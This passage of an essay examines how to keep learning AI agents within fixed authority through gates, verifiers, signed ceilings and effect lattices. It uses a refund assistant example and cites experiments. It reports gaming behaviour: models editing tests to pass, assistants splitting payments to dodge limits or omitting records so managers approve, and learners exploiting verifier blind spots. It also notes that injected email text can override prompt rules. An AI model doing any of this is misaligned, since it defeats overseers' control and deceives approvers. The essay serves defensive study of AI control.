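# Separating learning from authority: can an AI system get better at preparing decisions without widening what it may do?

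## What learning and authority mean here

An adaptive AI system keeps changing after its operator puts it to work. A shop might use one as an assistant that reads customers' orders and drafts refund decisions. The assistant may pay refunds of up to $50 itself, but larger ones need a manager's approval, and it may not edit the payment rules. The shop wants the assistant to spot duplicate claims sooner and write drafts that the manager rarely has to correct. It also wants the $50 limit to keep the same meaning throughout the year. The question is whether, after a year of learning, the assistant can do anything that the shop did not permit on the first day.

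Developers mostly approach this by trying to train good dispositions into a system, then estimating how reliably it shows them. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator instead needs to know whether an agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) can exceed its permissions at all, and that anyone should be able to check the answer. They argue that training yields only a probability, and that its methods assume a fixed model, whereas a system that learns on the job changes after its developer has tested it. Whether an answer that anyone can check exists depends a good deal on how one defines learning and authority.

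### Ability and permission

Capability is what a system is able to do, and authority is what it is permitted to do. The two can easily differ. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on computer security by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes an airline where boarding staff may print the passenger list for their flights and reservation staff may not. The reservation staff surely know how to print it, but the airline doesn't let them, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

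The authority ceiling is the full set of actions that an operator has granted a system. For the refund assistant, that means reading orders, drafting decisions and paying refunds of up to $50. Current authority is the part of the ceiling in force now. If the shop halts automatic payments for a week during a burst of fraud, current authority shrinks while the ceiling stays the same. Widening is any change that permits an action not permitted before, and narrowing is the reverse.

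A proposal is an action or decision that the system has put forward but that has not yet taken effect. An $80 refund waiting in the manager's queue and a $30 refund in the instant before the payment system accepts it are both proposals. The gate is the component that allows or refuses each proposal. In the shop, it might be a few lines of code that compare the amount with $50 and hold anything larger until the manager approves. The system can learn to make different proposals without any change to what the gate allows.

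*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and attaches that permission to particular actions. One participant may have the right to propose, another to approve, and a third to stop the work. Changing an authorisation rule is also an action that requires authority. Permission to pay $50 and permission to raise the payment limit from $50 to $500 are therefore separate grants, even if the same software handles both.

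Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over their board, executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The shop's manager has formal authority over every refund above $50. If the manager has three hundred drafts to clear before lunch and accepts them all unread, the assistant has real authority over those refunds, even though no rule has changed. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a participant can also shape a decision by controlling which evidence and alternatives the decision-maker sees. An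 assistant that summarises a customer's complaint for the manager has some of that influence from the first day.

### What changes when a deployed system learns

"Learning" covers several kinds of change. The shop or its supplier may retrain the model on past refunds, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The assistant may add to its memory, the stored notes it consults in later cases, such as a note that one courier loses a lot of parcels. Someone may revise the prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives with each case, or the system may revise it after a run of mistakes. The assistant may save a skill, a procedure from past work that it reuses later. Its tools, the outside programs it calls to look up an order or make a payment, may also change.

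Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. Retraining usually has a date and a person in charge, and the shop can test the new version before installing it. Memories and skills can accumulate during ordinary work without anyone deciding to add them. A new version of a tool can change what an action does even though the assistant has learned nothing. For example, if a supplier adds bulk payments to the refund tool, an old permission to "use the refund tool" covers more than it did.

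Recent proposals disagree about which changes count as learning and which widen authority. Qin and colleagues let weights, memory, skills and tool versions change without limit, and freeze only the agent's mandate, its absolute prohibitions and its authority ceiling. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a proposal for robots and other agents with bodies, also lets competence grow without limit, but requires a signed act to widen the agent's list of capabilities or the layout of its memory. Getting better at detecting forged receipts would count as learning under both proposals. A payment tool that gains the ability to issue store credit is harder to classify. *Governable Individuals* would require a signature for an addition to the list of capabilities, whereas Qin and colleagues would allow the new tool version without one and rely on the gate to refuse any use beyond the authority ceiling.

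### Three routes to wider authority

A shop that finds its assistant controlling more than it did on the first day could have arrived there in three ways.

The assistant may have changed its own limit, perhaps by editing the number in a payment rules file that it can write to. Qin and colleagues group this with editing a test instead of fixing the code, as shortcuts that a capable agent may find when it is under pressure to score well. The agent need not intend any harm; it may just be trying to clear a backlog when a rule blocks it. Checking who has access to the file today is not enough to rule this out. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access the file, one checks whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.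 The refund assistant may have no write access to the payment rules but still be able to edit a staff account that does.

An assistant can also learn new methods that achieve more within a fixed limit. If a customer is owed $120, it may learn that three payments of $40 go through without the manager, or that sending replacement goods does not count as a refund. Strictly, its authority has not widened, since the rules as written always allowed these actions. The shop had granted more than it meant to, which became clear only when the assistant grew more capable.

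People may also hand over more to the system. After a good quarter, the manager might raise the limit from $50 to $200, openly widening the system's authority, as the manager has the right to do. Or the manager might keep the limit at $50 but stop reading the drafts, which hands over more without changing the system's formal authority.

Engineers can test whether the assistant is able to change its own limit, and whether the shop has drawn that limit tightly enough to hold against new methods. They can build a gate, attack it and count the failures. What people grant the assistant, and how carefully they read what they approve, depend on workload, incentives and who answers for mistakes. A gate can't settle these matters, because it opens for any manager's approval, whether the manager was careful or tired.

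### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The engineering questions are older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) treated as the main threat a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program. A barrier around the machine would not stop such a person. The study's preferred solution was a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and everything they might use, and checks each attempted use against a list of what the user or program may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations in the cells. An authority outside the program decides which operations are allowed.

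Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must always be invoked; if some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. It must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

A commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break in had succeeded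 several times, so the system was not tamper-proof. Even if those teams had failed, Anderson would not have been much reassured, because an unsuccessful attack leaves a system's security unknown. Similarly, a first year without incidents does not establish that a refund assistant is secure.

Least privilege is the companion idea. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident, and when something goes wrong it shortens the list of programs to audit. The refund assistant should therefore have no access to payroll, however harmless that access might look. Two of their other principles apply directly to the shop:

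- Every access needs its own check, and designers should be wary of remembering earlier results. If the shop lowers the limit to $30 at noon, a payment service that stored the morning's answer will go on paying $50.
- The default should be refusal. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let things through, and nobody may notice.

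These ideas suit learning systems well because the monitor's protection never depended on predicting what the program would do. The panel assumed the program was hostile, and under that assumption an assistant that rewrites its own procedures overnight is no harder to handle than a hostile user who brings a new program each morning. Qin and colleagues build on both ideas and prove a conservation theorem: under stated conditions, nothing an agent learns can widen its authority without the operator's signature.

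The old design's size requirement creates a problem here. A large language model that judged each refund would be harder to analyse as a gate than GCOS was. A gate that only compares each amount with $50 is easy to verify, but it will pass three $40 payments that together make up one $120 refund.

### Advice without action

An older proposal would avoid much of this by giving the system no authority to act. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then executes the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the rest to them. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and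 displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky argued that programmers can stop a program after the calculation wherever that is a separate step, and that nearly all existing software already allowed this. A refund assistant built as a tool would draft every refund but leave the payment to a person.

Even this proposal allowed a tool's authority to widen. A tool might need to gather more data, and Karnofsky suggested that people could review its requests at first, then skip particular review steps once those steps had clearly proved to work. That is sensible enough, but it also means people grant a system more authority as it performs well.

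The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, objects on two grounds. One is economic. On this view, users want the task done, and advice about it is a poor substitute. As a machine gets faster at its share of a job, the human share comes to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed. People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own errors.

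Gwern also argues that a system that can choose its actions will perform better, even at prediction, because it can choose what to learn from. This is a strong argument, but it weakens the case for a fixed limit on authority less than it first appears to. Most of the actions Gwern lists are internal, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which examples to train on, and none of these requires the power to move money. The shop can let its assistant pick which old cases to study without changing its payment limit. However, an assistant free to vary refunds on live customers would learn things that aren't in the manager's files. Gwern cites a similar case in AlphaGo, the Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself, exploring positions that weren't in its data from human games. But AlphaGo could explore without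 affecting anything outside the game, while a shop has no perfect simulator of its customers.

The economic objection has held up better. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI labs are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and because users want it. An AI's advice can also push toward making it more agentic. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan within its controller's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may well be the most effective one. For example, a purely advisory refund assistant asked how to cut waiting times might recommend that the shop let it pay refunds directly, and the recommendation might be correct.

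An advisory system still has influence. Gwern notes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that drivers who follow Google Maps or Waze can change traffic across a whole area, although neither program steers a car. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a tool has no formal authority but may have a great deal of real authority.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a different separation, between learning, the process that develops a system, and competence, what the finished system does. In his model, comprehensive AI services, Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform particular tasks, including the development of new services. Some of the services developed may be agents, so the model allows systems to act. Drexler argues that learning and competence are separable in practice as well as in principle, and that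 adding new capabilities does not require a system to modify itself. Experience from many deployed copies can feed one central training process, as with self-driving vehicles. For the shop, this would mean that assistants in a hundred branches send their records to the supplier, who trains and tests the next version, and each branch then installs it under the same $50 limit.

Drexler also expects competition to provide little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Gwern seems to disagree, but the two may largely be talking about different decisions. Strategic choices are few and slow, so an hour of a director's time adds little to their cost, whereas $40 refunds are numerous and customers have to wait for the manager. If both are right, AI systems will gradually gain authority, starting with routine decisions, where each grant looks too small to argue about.

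Drexler's arrangement lets the operator check each new version at release, provided that the deployed copy doesn't change between releases. But the agents that Qin and colleagues have in mind save memories and skills as they work, so an assistant may differ on Friday from the version that the shop tested on Monday. A check at release therefore cannot be the only way of enforcing the limit.

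## Keeping the permission check out of the learner's reach

If an assistant can learn between releases, the shop has to check each action when the assistant attempts it, and keep that check where learning can't alter it. The easiest option is to write a limit into the assistant's prompt, such as "never pay more than $50 without approval". *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis that treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, explains that this is weak because the rule reaches the model in the same input as the customers' emails. Text in an email can therefore override the rule, however carefully the shop words it.

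Trained good behaviour has a different weakness in that further learning can erode it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined with every kind of self-modification it examined: changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. Most of the evidence comes from agents that work with text and code. In the one case of an agent that operates a computer screen, the rate of unsafe completions on a safety test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey also cites work in which agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later, riskier ones. This doesn't show that every learning agent becomes less safe, but a limit that has to last all year shouldn't depend on a disposition that ordinary work can change.

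Several recent papers state the resulting rule in similar terms. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states that "creating capabilities must not confer authority", and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about capabilities that an agent learns or discovers. Qin and colleagues go further, offering a design that enforces the rule, a proof, and measurements of how well the design works.

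### The frozen statement and the gate

In Qin and colleagues' design, which they call governed individuation, the operator sets the agent's limits in a machine-readable statement before the agent starts work. The statement gives the agent's purpose, what it must never do, and its authority ceiling. For the refund assistant, it would include the $50 limit and the ban on editing the payment rules.

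A hash function then turns the statement into a short string of characters, the agent's identity digest. Changing even one character of the statement, such as adding a zero to turn $50 into $500, produces a different digest, and there is no practical way to find another statement with the same digest. Each time the agent starts up, anyone with a copy of the statement can recompute the digest and compare it with the published one to check for changes.

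A hash of the statement stays the same however much the assistant learns. Developers often hash the software itself instead, but that doesn't work well for a learning agent. *Governable Individuals*, a companion paper from the same team, points out that a hash of the model's weights is out of date after the first update in the field.

While the agent runs, every action it proposes goes to the gate. The verifier works out what the action would read, change or spend, without using the agent's description of it. The gate lets the action through only if those effects are within the ceiling.

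The design depends most on the rule that the agent's learned parts may shape its proposals in any way, but may not write to the statement, the ceiling, the gate's code or the store of operator signatures. In the proof this rule is an assumption, and engineers have to enforce it by ordinary means. The shop might run the gate on a separate machine, under an account that the assistant can't use. It would also have to make sure that the assistant can't edit any other account with access, which is the problem Saltzer and Schroeder raised with O'Hara's file.

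The startup check detects a changed statement but does not prevent the change, and between startups only the write rule protects the statement. The check also does not identify the model, so it would miss a supplier quietly replacing the one behind the assistant. Qin and colleagues tested whether 24 fixed multiple-choice questions about what an agent should do in various situations could reveal such a swap. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave the same 24 answers, all of which the researchers considered sound. A shop can therefore verify which limits it set without knowing which model is working under them. The design allows for this, since the gate should hold for any model.

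### Why learning does not raise the ceiling

Suppose the gate makes n checks during a run. A violation is an action that takes effect outside the ceiling. Theorem 1 puts an upper bound on the chance of even one violation:

P(at least one violation in n checks) ≤ V(n) + B + H

V(n) is the chance that the verifier passes a forbidden effect as permitted at least once in n checks. B is the chance that an action gets around the gate, or that the gate's code does not do what its designers intended. H is the chance that someone defeats the cryptography, either by finding a second statement with the same hash or by forging the operator's signature.

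The proof takes four steps:

1. No learned part can write to the ceiling or the gate. At the thousandth check they are still the ones the agent started with, and the hash identifies which ones those were.
2. The gate passes a proposal only if the verifier's estimate of its effect lies within the ceiling.
3. Suppose a forbidden effect happens anyway. Then either the verifier's estimate was wrong, or the action did not go through a working gate, or the ceiling or gate in force was not the one that the hash identified.
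4. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Adding up the three gives the bound.

The sum does not include anything the agent has learned. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the agent forms a principle about which actions to avoid, and that principle may be quite wrong. It affects which proposals reach the gate, but the gate applies the same test to all of them. A further theorem extends the result to new skills that an agent assembles from steps whose effects are already available to the verifier.

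With modern cryptography, H is negligible. B is harder to judge because nobody can reliably quantify undiscovered bugs. V(n) grows with use and can become large even when the verifier is very good. If a retailer's assistant makes about 550 proposals a day, or 200,000 a year, and the verifier wrongly passes a forbidden effect once in every million checks, then V(n) is at most 200,000 × 0.000001 = 0.2. The chance of at least one violation during the year could therefore be as high as 20%, before adding B and H. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 18%. After five years the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. To keep the risk for one year below one in a thousand, the verifier would have to err less than once in 200 million checks.

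The bound also treats all violations alike, so a $51 refund counts the same as an emptied account. This is a reason to keep a second, cruder limit behind the gate, such as a daily cap on total payments. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends physical or spending limits for consequential actions because a system can undo only the kinds of effect its recovery procedure covers.

### Widening needs a signature

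When the shop wants to change the ceiling, for example by raising the limit from $50 to $200, the operator signs the change with a private cryptographic key, and the new statement gets a new hash. Anyone trying to widen the ceiling without that signature would have to forge it, find a different statement with the same hash, or bypass the gate's implementation. Theorem 3 bounds the chance of success by the sum of the chances of those three events. The signature also refers to the hash of the agent it was made for, so nobody can reuse it to widen the authority of an agent with a different statement.

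Narrowing permissions needs no signature, and even the agent may do it. If a wave of fraudulent claims arrives overnight, for example, the assistant can lower its limit without waiting for the person who holds the key. Raising the limit again counts as widening, so someone has to sign for it. A fraudster who can set off false alarms could therefore stop the assistant from working for a while, but could not make it pay out more.

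### Testing the gate

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on software maintenance. In each task, a language model received a faulty program and a check that the program failed, and it had to edit files until the check passed. The model could write anything to any file, including the one containing the check. The gate allowed the model to read ordinary files and fix code, but blocked it from changing tests, logs and policy files or reading secrets.

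The researchers ran two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the gate, and kept telling them that the check was still failing. Mistral proposed something forbidden in 27% of runs and Qwen in 31%, but the rates differed greatly between tasks. On tasks that a model could solve honestly, it rarely or never touched the check. On its hardest task, each model tried to rewrite the check in all twelve runs. An operator would have struggled to predict which tasks would lead to these attempts.

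The forbidden edits took effect without the gate, but none did with it, on any task in any run. Qin and colleagues rightly describe this zero as a property of the construction rather than an estimate, because their monitor both blocked edits and determined which edits counted as forbidden. Almost no other result was possible, so the experiment's real finding is how often the models attempted forbidden edits.

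The gate did not seem to hinder proper fixes. On one task involving even Fibonacci numbers, Qwen found a proper fix in all twelve runs with the gate and in nine of twelve without it. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, so this is better evidence that the gate does little harm than that it helps. On each model's hardest task, no run found a proper fix with or without the gate, so the gate stopped the cheating but the program stayed broken.

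None of the edits to the checks produced a pass, because the two models weren't good enough at cheating. Both are far weaker than the systems companies deploy in late 2026. A stronger model would probably need to cheat less often, but it would also be better at finding a way past the gate.

### How often the verifier is wrong

Qin and colleagues measured the verifier's error by attacking it. They picked four forbidden effects: changing the file used to grade the work, reading a secret, changing the policy and tampering with the log. They tried to reach each effect in eight ways and ran all 32 attempts against four verifiers of increasing depth.

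| What the verifier examines | Forbidden attempts passed, out of 32 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 24 | 0.75 |
| The action's text, searched for forbidden terms | 16 | 0.50 |
| The file the action refers to, worked out in advance | 8 | 0.25 |
| The files the action opens as it runs | 0 | 0.00 |

The verifier that did worst grants permission by name, which *Governable Individuals* calls a common default in the software that runs agents. A shop that simply allows its assistant to "use the refund tool" relies on this kind of check. The results are good evidence for judging actions by their effects.

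The final zero is less informative because, according to *Governable Individuals*, the suite included attempts that had defeated the earlier verifiers before the fourth one existed. The team therefore built the new verifier knowing what it had to catch, and its perfect score shows that they fixed the failures they had found. The new verifier also monitors only the files opened within a single running program. Covering other programs started by that program would require tracing at the operating system level.

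### The worst proposal a learner could find

Qin and colleagues conclude that their guarantee holds no matter how wrong the agent's judgement becomes. Theorem 1 supports this only under a strict reading of V(n).

A verifier is normally an ordinary program that gives the same answer whenever it gets the same proposal in the same circumstances. If it errs once in a million checks, that is usually because it mishandles a kind of proposal that comes up once in a million. Learning can change how often that kind comes up, because it changes what the agent proposes. Suppose the shop's verifier gets the amount wrong when a refund combines a gift card with a foreign currency. Such refunds are very rare in the first year. Then one goes through for $90, a waiting customer is satisfied, and the assistant saves the method as a skill. Soon it uses the method for one refund in ten, and the verifier's error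 rate has risen from one in a million to one in ten without any change to the verifier.

The bound is therefore independent of learning only if V(n) is the verifier's chance of error on the worst stream of proposals a learner could ever learn to produce. If V(n) is instead an error rate measured on last year's proposals, the bound holds only while the assistant keeps making the same kinds of proposals.

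A learner can find a blind spot without looking for one. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a very simple creature in a dish, steered by programs that were given no goal or reward. Programs that kept the creature near food lasted longer and so left more copies of themselves. In the first version of the dish, selection settled on a nearly constant backward push, which exploited a quirk of the simulated physics to hold the creature just inside the feeding area. The push made no use of the sensors provided, and a hand-built program that did use them performed better. The experiment had no permission check, but an assistant that saves whatever gets refunds past one is under a similar kind of selection.

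Thirty-two attempts cannot establish a worst case. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, a verifier with a true error rate of 9% would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The results were also the same for all four forbidden effects, so the test is closer to eight independent trials than to 32, and eight trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of around 30%. Supporting a figure of one in a million would take about three million trials without an error, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought to try.

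Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a similar theorem that has no probabilities in it, which makes the condition easier to see. They distinguish the effects an action requests, as the monitor understands them, from the effects it actually has. They assume that every protected effect goes through the monitor, that the agent can't control the monitor, and that any authority the agent passes on stays within a ceiling the user has set. They also require that, every time the monitor admits an action, its actual effects are no more than the requested ones. The rest follows in one line:

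actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current authority ⊆ authority ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The first link is the difficult one, and even a software update can break it. Suppose the supplier changes the refund tool to add return postage automatically. The assistant requests $48, the gate compares $48 with $50 and lets the refund through, and the customer receives $55. Zhang and Zhang's theorem doesn't apply to that payment because its condition has failed. In Qin and colleagues' version, the payment is absorbed into V(n), where an operator could easily overlook it.

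### Verifiers that refuse when in doubt

Whether any verifier can meet this condition depends on what actions the agent can take. *Governable Individuals* concedes that no general solution exists for an agent that can run any program. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do. The paper calls its guarantee "a reduction, not a miracle" because the ceiling holds if the verifier is sound, which leaves all the difficulty in building such a verifier.

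One solution is to restrict the actions. If the refund assistant can act only by filling in a form with an order number and an amount, the verifier has very little to work out, and engineers could plausibly check every case. Using a second language model as the verifier makes the check more complex. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that such a model still reads text the agent controls, so a learner could discover what text gets an action approved.

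The other option is a verifier that may block permitted actions but never approves a forbidden one. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is always right, but not one that rejects every action it can't confirm is permitted. At the extreme, a verifier that rejects everything never lets a violation through. Whether this approach is practical depends on how much legitimate work the verifier would block.

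*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that type commands into a computer. Its gate first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that the real files stay unchanged, and holds back any outgoing network requests. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates the record into a few basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of them, the gate makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. The translation is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and later writes to another, the gate treats the contents of the first as copied into the second, even if they weren't.

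On two collections of coding-agent runs, this gate blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless runs in one and 5.0% in the other. Many operators would accept those error rates if a person can deal with the refusals. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. It also excludes interactions with things the gate can't trace, such as databases and background services, although the gate can detect these interactions and block them all. The approach suits refunds badly because the payment happens on another company's computers, and a person can't tell from a record of file operations whether the customer deserved the money.

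Sistla and colleagues also wrote their policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the gate's security records unchanged. The proofs cover the policy engine but not the translation from operating-system records to basic actions, which the team tested with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. An operator also has to trust the core of the operating system, which is far larger than the GCOS supervisor that Anderson thought too big to analyse completely.

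Getting every action to the gate is a separate problem, and it corresponds to B in Theorem 1. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent's model, memory, tools and any programs it starts inside a single boundary with a small number of exits. Its design gives three guarantees, whatever the agent does and however well the monitor judges:

- Every effect that leaves the boundary passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
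- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees hold only if there are no other exits, but *Kairos* has to make one exception. The most capable models run on their suppliers' computers, so the agent must constantly send text to one of them. The design treats that channel as internal and assumes the supplier isn't working with the attacker. A shop that uses such a model would make the same assumption about its customers' data.

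### Effects that pass through a person

An $80 refund that the manager approves is not a violation under Theorem 1, because the manager has the right to approve it. Suppose the assistant learns over the year that managers tend to approve drafts that describe a loyal customer and omit the customer's three earlier claims. The shop will then pay refunds it would have refused if the manager had seen the full record, even though the gate works correctly every time. The three terms in the bound would not change, because none of them describes the approver.

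Theorem 3 has the same gap. It bounds the chance of a forged signature, but if the assistant's reports lead the operator to believe wrongly that a $200 limit is safe, the signature is genuine and the widening is valid. *Governable Individuals* acknowledges that the operator's key and attention are "now the root of trust", and that asking for signatures too often turns signing into a ritual. It leaves open how many requests an operator can handle before that happens.

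### Limits on what the agent may learn

The gate judges actions and leaves learning alone. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, would restrict both. This is a theoretical work with no experiments, which tries to define what an assistant acting on someone's behalf must be like in order to remain answerable to them. Ferreira describes the agent's state as its picture of the situation, its intentions, its memory, its constraints and a profile of what matters. After each action, an update rule takes the old state and the outcome and produces a new state, along with new values for whatever numbers the agent learns. The requirement of bounded adaptation is:

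(new state, new learned parameters) ∈ admissible updates

The symbol ∈ means "is one of". The set of admissible updates depends on the agent's current state and parameters, the latest outcome, and its mandate, which is the record of what the person has authorised. The learning process may choose any update in the set but cannot enlarge the set. Authority and hard constraints are outside ordinary learning and change only with explicit approval. The learning process also may not revise the constraints that govern it. To enforce these limits, Ferreira requires two checkpoints that are not learned, one on what the agent may perceive and one on what it may do.

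Like Qin and colleagues, Shkolnikov proposes that adaptation should change what a system attempts, while an outside authority determines what it may carry out. Shkolnikov has not tested this part of the design.

The two approaches differ in how they treat learning below the ceiling. Qin and colleagues rely on the gate to catch anything that goes too far, whereas Ferreira's rule would forbid some updates before they had led to any action. This difference could matter for the assistant that leaves out earlier claims. The gate has nothing to refuse in that case, but the shop could decide in advance that the assistant may learn from whether refunds turned out to be justified and not from whether the manager approved them.

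*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a related case for checking an update when the agent adopts it and again when the agent uses it. The survey's concern is information that gradually gains influence, as an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then part of a routine. In the shop, the note about the courier that loses parcels might become "claims about this courier are usually genuine", and later a skill that pays those claims without opening the order. The gate would pass all of these payments because each is under $50.

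Checking updates is harder than checking actions, because a gate evaluates one proposal at a time, while an update can affect everything the agent does afterwards. A person can make a reasonable guess about the effect of a written note. The shop can't read a change to billions of weights and see what it will do, although it can record which data produced the change and keep the old version, as Ferreira recommends. Ferreira lists detecting manipulated feedback, or drift slow enough to escape review, as an open problem. Bounded adaptation also only defines what a compliant agent would be like, so an operator would still have to show that a particular agent complies. The gate is the better tool for a hard limit on payments, and checks on updates are more useful for the drafts and habits that a gate lets through.

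Both approaches also take the limit as given. *Governable Individuals* warns that an operator can freeze the wrong boundary, one so tight that the agent is useless or so loose that it never needs to ask for more. Ferreira similarly argues that what a person meant by a mandate and what the system recorded may differ from the start, as they did for the shop whose rule let a $120 refund through in three payments.

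## Defining the limit by effects, combinations and totals

The shop's rule failed because it limited single payments, while the shop cared about the total the customer received. The simplest alternative is a list of permitted actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. That works tolerably for ordinary software, whose programmers fixed its methods before release, but a learning system keeps inventing new ones. Suppose the assistant saves a skill called "goodwill adjustment". The gate blocks the skill, which may be useful, unless someone adds its name to the list. But approving the name doesn't limit what the skill does, so it could do anything, including edit the payment rules.

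Names also leave out the details that matter most. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In Stripe's public toolkit, the model supplies the amount, currency and customer, and the toolkit passes them on. Developers can add their own check. Mellafe Zuvic built one that compares recipients with an approved list and amounts with a ceiling. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, though an earlier version had accepted an amount that was not a number.

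Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose writing limits in terms of effects. An effect consists of an action (such as reading, disclosing or spending), the thing it acts on and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. "Use the refund tool" then becomes "pay up to $50 to the card that bought order 1182". A signed contract for each tool lists everything that a call could do, and the gate refuses a call if the tool has no contract or if the contract goes beyond the grant. Each contract applies to one version of a tool, so if a supplier's update starts adding return postage to refunds, the assistant can't use the new version until someone signs a new contract. Wei and Xiong have specified this design but not yet measured it in operation, and they acknowledge that a wrong contract would silently break its guarantees.

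### An effect lattice

Qin and colleagues arrange effects in a lattice. This is a set in which some elements rank above others, and in which any two elements have a join, the lowest element that ranks at or above both. Suppose the shop distinguishes four classes of effect:

- R: reading customer records
- N: sending a message outside the shop
- P: paying a refund of up to $50
- C: changing the payment rules

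The effect of an action is the set of classes it exercises. With four classes, there are 16 possible effects, from the empty set to all four. One effect ranks below another if the other contains it, and the join of two effects is their union.

The shop's authority ceiling is {R, N, P}. Looking up an order and refunding it has the effect {R, P}, which is within the ceiling, so the gate allows it. A "goodwill adjustment" that edits the payment rules has the effect {C}, which is outside the ceiling, so the gate blocks it whatever the assistant calls it. Every new skill the assistant invents still has one of the same 16 effects.

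Neither P nor C ranks above the other, so an update that grants C and gives up P counts as widening and needs the operator's signature, even though the number of permitted classes stays the same. An operator can also divide a class into grades, such as no payment, a payment of up to $50 and a larger payment.

### Permitted parts, forbidden whole

Two permitted actions can combine into something that the operator would forbid. In Qin and colleagues' example, an agent is allowed to read a secret and to send data over a network, and it does one after the other. The refund assistant emails customers, and it might also read stored card details to match a refund to the original card. A skill that emails one customer's card details to another would use only these two permissions.

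Joining the two effects doesn't reveal the problem, because the join of {R} and {N} is {R, N}, which lies within the ceiling. The same is true of any pair of permitted effects. Their join is by definition the lowest element above both, so a ceiling above both is also above their join. An ordinary reply, in which the assistant looks up an order and tells the customer when the parcel left, also has the effect {R, N}. A gate that uses only these four classes therefore has to treat the reply and the leak alike.

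Qin and colleagues therefore add an interaction term:

effect(a, then b) = effect(a) ⊔ effect(b) ⊔ interaction(a, b)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. The shop could add a fifth class, F, for card details leaving the shop, and keep it out of the ceiling. An ordinary reply has no interaction, so its effect is still {R, N}. The leak has the interaction {F}, so its total effect is {R, N, F} and the gate blocks it.

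Their Theorem 2 uses this term to show that an agent can keep building new skills without exceeding its ceiling. It applies to skills that combine basic steps by running them in sequence, choosing between them or repeating them a limited number of times. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every basic step, the verifier has a certified estimate that covers everything the step can do.
2. When two pieces run in sequence, the verifier's estimate for the whole must cover both pieces and every interaction they could produce. For choices and repetitions, it must cover every possible path.
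3. Any skill is built up from basic steps in this way, so by induction the estimate for a skill of any length covers its actual effects.
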